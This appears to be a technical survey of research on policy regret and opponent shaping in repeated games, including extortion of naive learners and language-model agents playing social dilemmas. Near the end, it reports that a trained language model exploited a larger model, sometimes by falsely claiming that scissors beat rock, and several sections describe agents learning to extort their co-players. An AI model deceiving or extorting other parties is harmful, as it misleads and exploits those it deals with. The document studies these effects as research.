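Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects has no external regret, because defecting was the better reply to every move the opponent made. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 3 per round, but defecting against the same moves would have earned 5, so its external regret grows by 2 each round. Every cooperation adds at least 1 to external regret, so any agent whose external regret grows more slowly than $T$ must defect against tit-for-tat in nearly every round. It then earns about 1 per round instead of the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

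### What makes an opponent learnable

In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) ask when an agent can keep its policy regret low in a Markov game. Play consists of $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. In each episode, the opponent chooses its policy in response to the agent's policies so far, including the current one. An opponent with memory 1 reacts only to the current policy, and one with memory 0 doesn't react.

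If the opponent's memory is unlimited, policy regret can grow in proportion to $T$ whatever the agent does. For example, an opponent might give the agent 1 per episode when generous and 0 when hostile. It is hostile forever if the agent's first policy was a particular policy $\pi^1$, and otherwise generous forever. An agent that happens to start with $\pi^1$ earns nothing, although any other policy would have earned $T$. Its external regret is zero, since no policy earns anything against a hostile opponent.

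For any learning algorithm, we can choose $\pi^1$ to be the policy it is most likely to play first. If there are $n$ policies, the algorithm starts with $\pi^1$ with probability at least $1/n$, so its expected policy regret is at least $T/n$. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because the agent makes the decisive choice before it has any information and can never undo it.

Limiting the opponent's memory isn't enough. The table shows what Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove for a game with about $S$ states in which the agent has $A$ actions.

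| Opponent | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Remembers everything | can be proportional to $T$ |
| Ignores the agent, but switches among $L$ policies in any order | can be of order $\sqrt{T\,(SA/L)^L}$ |
| Reacts to the current policy by a fixed rule | can be of order $\min(T, \text{number of policies})$ |
| Reacts to the last $m$ policies by a fixed, "consistent" rule | at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors |

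In the second row, the agent doesn't know which policy the opponent uses in each episode, so the opponent's choice acts as a hidden state. (The game in this proof has more states, $SA+S$.) If $L$ equals $S$, the factor $(SA/L)^L$ is $A^L$, which grows exponentially with the number of opponent policies.

The third row relies on an opponent that responds to one secret policy with an action that gives the agent a reward of 1 at the last step, and to every other policy with an action that gives nothing. Trying a wrong policy rules out only that policy, so the agent has to go through them one by one. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic Markov policies, or about $10^{30}$.

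A consistent opponent rules this out, because it must respond in the same way to two of the agent's policies in any state and step where they choose the same action. With a longer memory, the same applies to sequences of policies. In the example with $10^{30}$ policies, an agent facing a consistent opponent with memory 1 has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 responses to learn.

When the opponent has a longer memory, the agent also has to avoid changing policy too often, because after each change the opponent is still reacting partly to old policies. The algorithm for this case plays each new policy for $m-1$ episodes before it starts to collect data. Its guarantee gets worse if some states are hard to reach. Both of the paper's algorithms search through the whole set of policies, so they need few episodes but a great deal of computation.

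A perfectly rational opponent can violate consistency, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for an opponent that pursues its own interests. Suppose the opponent decides at the first step whether to enter a state where the agent will either share a reward or keep it. The right decision depends on the agent's policy at the second step, so the opponent should respond differently to two policies that agree at the first step but differ at the second. An opponent that best-responds to the current policy is an important case because the policy-regret benchmark is then the Stackelberg value of the Markov game.

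*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the theory to games in which neither player sees the state. It replaces consistency with a smoothness condition, under which the opponent's response at each step may change at most in proportion to the change in what it would expect the agent to do at that step. The agent's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state within a few steps. Policy regret is then of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound means no algorithm can improve on this rate. The opponent's memory $m$ adds only a term proportional to $m \log T$.

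The algorithm keeps one policy for a whole phase, and the maximum phase length doubles each time. It ends a phase early if the data are inconsistent with the model under which the policy looked good. Arora also covers opponents that never completely forget old policies, as long as the influence of those policies fades geometrically.

### Competing with policies that use memory

An agent can also measure its regret against a more demanding benchmark, the best history-dependent policy in hindsight. In the single-agent problem this would make no difference, because the best memoryless policy does equally well. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that when the opponent changes, external regret against this benchmark can be very large, even in a game with one state and two actions per player.

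Each episode has $H$ steps, and the agent's only reward is 1 for matching the opponent's action at the last step. Before each episode, the opponent chooses its action for every step by tossing a fair coin, so no agent can match the last action more than half the time on average.

In hindsight, a policy with memory can look far better. It can use the opponent's first $H-1$ actions as a label for the episode and look up the right last action. With $H = 30$ there are about 537 million possible labels, and the chance that at least two of 10,000 episodes share a label is only about 9%. Some history-dependent policy therefore matches in nearly all 10,000 episodes, while the agent matches in about 5,000. The regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is exponential in $H$, even if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode.

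The winning policy only memorises coin tosses and would do no better than chance in the next episode, so the agent has missed nothing it could have learned. This lower bound is therefore a reason to choose a weaker benchmark rather than a sign that the agent has played badly.

Another lower bound from Liu and colleagues reflects a real loss. Suppose the opponent uses the same history-dependent policy in every episode and rewards the agent at the last step only if its earlier actions match a secret sequence. A policy that plays the sequence earns the reward every time and needs no memory beyond the step number. But with two actions per step, the agent may need about $2^{H-1}$ episodes to find the sequence. Liu and colleagues prove that if the agent sees only the opponent's actions, regret against the best Markov policy can be exponential in $H$, even in a game with a fixed number of states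 and actions.

If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the agent can keep its external regret against the best Markov policy to order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, because it can calculate how every alternative would have done against the revealed policy. This doesn't help with policy regret, because the revealed policy is only the opponent's response to what the agent actually did. Keeping external regret low can also be slow. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Liu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in all such games, even if the agent knows the rules and the opponent picks at random from a small, known set of Markov policies.

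## What happens when agents are trained to take others' learning into account?

An agent trained against naive learners, which ignore that others are learning, learns to exploit them. Two such agents can learn to cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but this depends on which other opponents they meet in training. Most of the evidence comes from small repeated games between two players.

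### From one learning step to many

The idea goes back to LOLA, the method introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Write $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ for the players' policy parameters and $V^1$ for the agent's return. A naive learner adjusts $\theta^1$ to increase $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2),$$

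where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the change the opponent would make in one naive learning step. This change depends on $\theta^1$, so the agent differentiates through it. In the earlier example from Kim and colleagues, where the agent earns $xy$ and one learning step takes $y$ from 1 to $1 - 0.5x$, a naive learner keeps raising $x$, but the LOLA objective, $x(1-0.5x)$, is largest at $x = 1$.

LOLA needs access to the opponent's parameters and considers only the next update. It also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong if the opponent uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other's learning without having to adapt to being shaped itself.

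In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues trained an agent across many of the opponent's updates. Their method, M-FOS, uses the meta-game described earlier, in which each move is a policy for a whole episode. It learns by trial and error, without differentiating the opponent's learning rule. As far as they knew, it was the first method to learn a well-known extortion strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

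### How to extort a learner

Meulemans and colleagues, who described the batched version of the meta-game in a 2024 paper, use these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, with the agent's payoff listed first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose the agent always defects after the other player has defected, and cooperates with probability $p$ after the other player has cooperated. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$ in every round, the long-run average payoffs are

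$$(2-p)\,q \ \text{ for the agent}, \qquad (2p-1)\,q \ \text{ for the other player}.$$

As long as $p$ is above 1/2, the other player does best by always cooperating. With $p = 5/7$, it earns 3/7 per round by doing so, while the agent earns 9/7. This is three times as much as the other player earns, and more than the 1 the agent would get from mutual cooperation. A naive learner learns to cooperate anyway, because every small increase in its cooperation raises its payoff. If the agent lowers $p$ towards 1/2, its payoff from a fully cooperative learner rises towards 1.5, but the learner gains less and less from cooperating.

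The agent needs to remember only the previous round to play this policy. But to discover that the policy is beneficial, it has to connect its current actions with what the learner does several episodes later.

### Giving an action the right credit

Meulemans and colleagues use a method called COALA-PG to train a recurrent neural network whose memory spans many episodes, so its input reflects how the other player has been learning. A naive learner updates after every episode, while the learning-aware agent updates only after $M$ episodes.

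The naive learner bases each update on $B$ games played in parallel. Suppose each episode has $T$ rounds, numbered consecutively from 1 to $MT$ across all the episodes, and let $m_l$ be the episode that contains round $l$. COALA-PG changes the network's weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{MT} \nabla \log \pi(a_l^{b} \mid h_l^{b}) \left( \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=l}^{m_l T} r_k^{b} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\ \sum_{k=m_l T+1}^{MT} r_k^{b'} \right)\right].$$

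The gradient of $\log\pi$ is the direction that makes action $a_l^b$ more likely after history $h_l^b$, and the large bracket is the credit the action receives. The first term in the bracket covers the rest of the current episode in the same game. The second term covers later episodes in all $B$ games, because the learner uses its updated policy in all of them.

For example, suppose there are 100 parallel games. Cooperating once in one game lowers the agent's reward in the current episode by 1, but it also shifts the learner's update slightly, so that the agent later earns an extra 0.03 in every game. These gains add up to 3, which is more than the 1 lost, so cooperating is worthwhile. The three methods that Meulemans and colleagues compare would credit this action as follows.

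| Method | Current episode | Later episodes | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | −1/100 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Standard gradient, each game separately | −1 | +0.03 | −0.97 |
| M-FOS, adapted to this setting | −1 | +0.03 | −0.97 |

The standard gradient leaves out the later gains in the other 99 games. The M-FOS version averages those gains over all 100 games but doesn't divide the current reward by 100. Either gradient would train the agent not to cooperate.

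COALA-PG also sums over the $B$ games instead of averaging, because one action has so little effect on the learner's update that averaging would make the signal vanish in large batches.

Against naive learners, agents trained with COALA-PG earned considerably more than those trained with the other two methods. They first kept the learners' defection rate low, then exploited them towards the end of the series, when there was little future learning left to influence. The M-FOS agents defected from the start. (Lu and colleagues had reached cooperation with M-FOS, but they used simple tables of probabilities and exact returns instead of a network and sampled games.)

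### When learning-aware agents meet each other

To find out when cooperation emerges, Meulemans and colleagues also studied a version without sampling noise, in which the agents follow exact gradients. Each policy consists of five cooperation probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The results come from 32 training runs that differ only in their random numbers.

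| Who trains together | What the learning-aware agents learn |
|---|---|
| One learning-aware agent and naive learners | To extort, even if the agent starts by always defecting |
| Two agents that have already learned to extort | To cooperate |
| A mixed group of learning-aware and naive agents | To cooperate with each other |
| Learning-aware agents only | To defect |

If two players both use the extortion rule above, cooperating with probability 5/7 after the other cooperates and never after the other defects, they eventually stop cooperating and both earn nothing in the long run. If one kept the rule, the other could earn 3/7 per round by always cooperating, so each has a reason to become more generous.

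In the last row, no agent updates its policy during the $M$ episodes over which the others add up their rewards. An agent therefore never sees how its defection affects what another player learns, and its best reply to a player that always defects is to defect as well. Adding naive learners changes this, because an agent that always defects misses the chance to extort them. Mutual defection among the far-sighted agents is then no longer an equilibrium, so they don't get stuck in it.

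The recurrent networks trained with COALA-PG showed the same pattern over five seeds. They cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners without being told which kind of opponent they faced. When the naive learners were removed from the group, the networks failed to cooperate.

### Why looking further ahead can hurt

These results help explain why LOLA agents cooperate with each other even without naive learners in the group. A later version of LOLA simulates several naive learning steps, starting from the other agent's current policy. After only a few steps, the simulated opponent still behaves much like the other LOLA agent, which is trying to extort. The agent therefore trains against both a learner and an extorter, as it would in a mixed group. After many steps, the simulated opponent no longer resembles the other LOLA agent and behaves only like a naive learner, so the agent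 learns only to extort.

In tests by Meulemans and colleagues over 64 seeds, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked ahead a few steps of each other's learning, but their rewards fell as the number of steps grew. To check whether constant defection explained the low rewards, the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, which showed that the frozen policy was extortionate. The LOLA agents had done badly because each was trying to extort the other. Looking further ahead lowered their rewards because each agent treated the other as a naive learner when it was actually another LOLA agent. Adding an ordinary gradient, which treats the other agent's current policy as fixed, improved their rewards.

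### Sharing a river

CleanUp-lite is a slightly richer test. Two players move around a grid of 20 cells with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Each apple a player picks is worth 1. In every step, a new patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35 if there is room, and a new apple grows in the orchard with probability

$$1 - \min(1,\ P/3),$$

where $P$ is the number of dirt patches. So with one patch an apple grows two-thirds of the time, and with three or more none grow. The game starts with three patches, so someone has to clean before anyone can eat, but each player would prefer to leave the cleaning to the other. A player can also "zap" the other from up to two cells away, which works 90% of the time and freezes the victim for five steps.

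Agents trained with COALA-PG against naive learners got them to do more of the cleaning and zap less. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew. In mixed groups, the COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and zapped less than agents trained with other methods. These results come from five seeds. Cooperation here requires a sequence of coordinated moves, so the method isn't limited to games with two actions. However, the grid is tiny and both players can see all of it.

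### Learning within a single episode

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show that agents can come to cooperate without separate naive learners. A recurrent network can learn in context, which means it uses the history so far to adapt to its opponent during an episode, without any change to its weights. Weis and colleagues argue that such an agent can be shaped just as a naive learner can.

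Their agents play 100-round games with the same payoffs as above. Half the games are against another learning agent and half against a random opponent that remembers only the previous round. Each random opponent has five cooperation probabilities, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, so a longer memory helps, as it did against other opponents with an unknown fixed rule.

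Weis and colleagues used two training algorithms. One is a standard reinforcement-learning method called A2C. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the whole game, including the agent's own actions. The agent then chooses action $a$ after history $x$ with probability proportional to

$$p(a \mid x)\, e^{\beta \hat Q(x,a)},$$

where $p$ is the network's prediction of its own action, $\hat Q$ is the action's value estimated by simulating 15 rounds with the network, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the value counts. Under both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other over ten seeds.

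The agents defected when Weis and colleagues removed the random opponents. They also defected when they were told at the start whether their opponent was another learning agent or random and, if random, what its probabilities were. Extra information can't hurt an optimal single agent, which can ignore it, but here both agents received extra information and both got less reward. Weis and colleagues argue that in both variants the agents had no reason to learn to adapt during an episode. An agent that doesn't adapt can't be extorted, so its partner has no reason to stop defecting.

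They then tested this explanation in three steps.

| Step | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent plays only random opponents | It identifies each opponent during the episode and plays a best response |
| 2 | A new agent plays against a frozen copy of the first | The new agent learns to extort it |
| 3 | Two extorters from step 2 play each other | Both become more cooperative, within episodes and over the course of training |

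In step 2, the extorter earned about 1.25 per round with A2C but only about 0.9 with predictive policy improvement, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Step 3 was less reliable with A2C, as the agents moved towards cooperation at first but in some seeds later went back to defecting. The test therefore supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that mutual extortion always leads to cooperation.

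### Language-model agents

Language models start with habits learned from human text, and many cooperate at first. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that ordinary reinforcement learning removes this tendency. They trained several open models, each against itself, in three social dilemmas, and all became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated fairly often at the start of training but defected by the end. The prompts called the actions A and B and didn't name the game, so the models could not simply recall the standard answer from their training data.

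LOLA is too expensive for models of this size, so Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. Let $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ be the advantages of the agent and its opponent at step $t$, meaning how much better the actions taken were for each of them than what they would expect on average. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

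$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. If the agent has been doing well lately, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the opponent. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training reinforces actions that hurt the opponent. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

In the hardest of the three games, two players split ten coins each round. Hidden rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values each coin at 10 and which at 1. The players exchange messages before proposing a split. The table gives average rewards per round over eight seeds, where "cooperators" are models trained to maximise the two players' combined reward and "defectors" are trained in the ordinary way.

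| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lose little to defectors and get most of the benefit of cooperating with each other, though they take advantage of unconditional cooperators. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new model against it, the new model learned to cooperate. A model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock.

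However, training was fragile. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a model from another family, all three runs broke down. The method also needs the other player's advantages during training, which a developer wouldn't have for a competitor's agent.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a small language model to exploit another. Their "shaper" updates only after several episodes, while its opponent, a naive learner, updates after each one. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. After training, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and the learner 0.10.

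No fixed policy could earn that much against a learner that best-responds to it. The learner can always get at least 1 by defecting, and if it gets 1, the shaper can get at most 3.67. The shaper instead cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. This resembles the earlier Top-and-Bottom game, where an agent earned more than the Stackelberg value by changing its policy over time. But the scores come from games played after training, so they don't show how long the learner would have tolerated such losses if it had kept learning.

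Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, two players get 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a player that hunts a stag alone gets nothing, so hunting hares is safer. Two naive learners usually settled on hares and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

### Which kind of memory helps

Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still ended up defecting and earned 1 each. The shaper's count carries over from one episode to the next, so it can see the effects of its opponent's updates, and it is also trained on its total reward over several episodes. The comparison shows that remembering the current episode isn't enough to shape an opponent, but it doesn't separate the effect of a longer memory from that of a longer horizon.

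In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that an agent can gain by changing its policy over time. They trained a small network, called DUOS, to act as a learning rule. After each 20-round match, it uses the agent's own experience to change the agent's policy for the next match. By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent using DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the matches with the agent using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the earlier policies had been necessary to teach it to cooperate. The order in which an agent uses its policies can therefore matter, even if each policy depends only on the last round.

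A longer memory isn't always an advantage for agents that haven't been trained to use it. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven language models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from 0 to 80. Cooperation stayed at 95% or higher in 10 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the other 18, the models tended to defect when they had no memory, cooperated most when they could see about five rounds or fewer, and cooperated less as the visible history grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds of history and 20.6% with 80.

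Replacing the visible history with invented cooperative rounds of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so the content of the history contributed to the problem, not just the length of the prompt. A single defection stayed in view for many rounds and could provoke further ones. An optimal agent in a fixed environment could ignore the extra rounds without losing anything, but these models didn't play optimally, and their partners' memories grew along with their own. There may be no memory length that is best in general. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) reports that even a minimal memory sharply reduced cooperation among Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that move around and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours.

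Language models may also fail to infer what they need from the history, even when they can use that information once told. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), Xie, Zhao and Wilson tested models in a hide-and-seek version of matching pennies, against programs that keep explicit beliefs about what their opponent will do. These beliefs are part of the augmented state. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-5.4 the program's current beliefs, it chose the best action in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%, in a small test with 54 decisions per condition. Asking the model to infer and report the beliefs itself did not reliably improve its predictions.

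### Meeting opponents from outside the training group

An agent that does well against the opponents it trained with may do badly against others. Lee and colleagues ran tournaments between DUOS and several earlier methods. DUOS, which had trained mostly against copies of itself and naive learners, had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma, even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It also learned to cooperate almost completely with copies of itself. A reconstruction of COALA-PG came last; it had been trained for shaping alone, without the mixed group that had produced cooperation in the original experiments.

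When two exploiters meet in the game of Chicken, both can do badly. Each player can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one goes straight, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, they crash and get nothing. M-FOS and a related method called SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, which can learn to give way, and they went straight. DUOS, using a rule trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, didn't give way to them, so most of their rounds ended in a crash. M-FOS and SHAPER also had the two lowest scores when each played a copy of itself.
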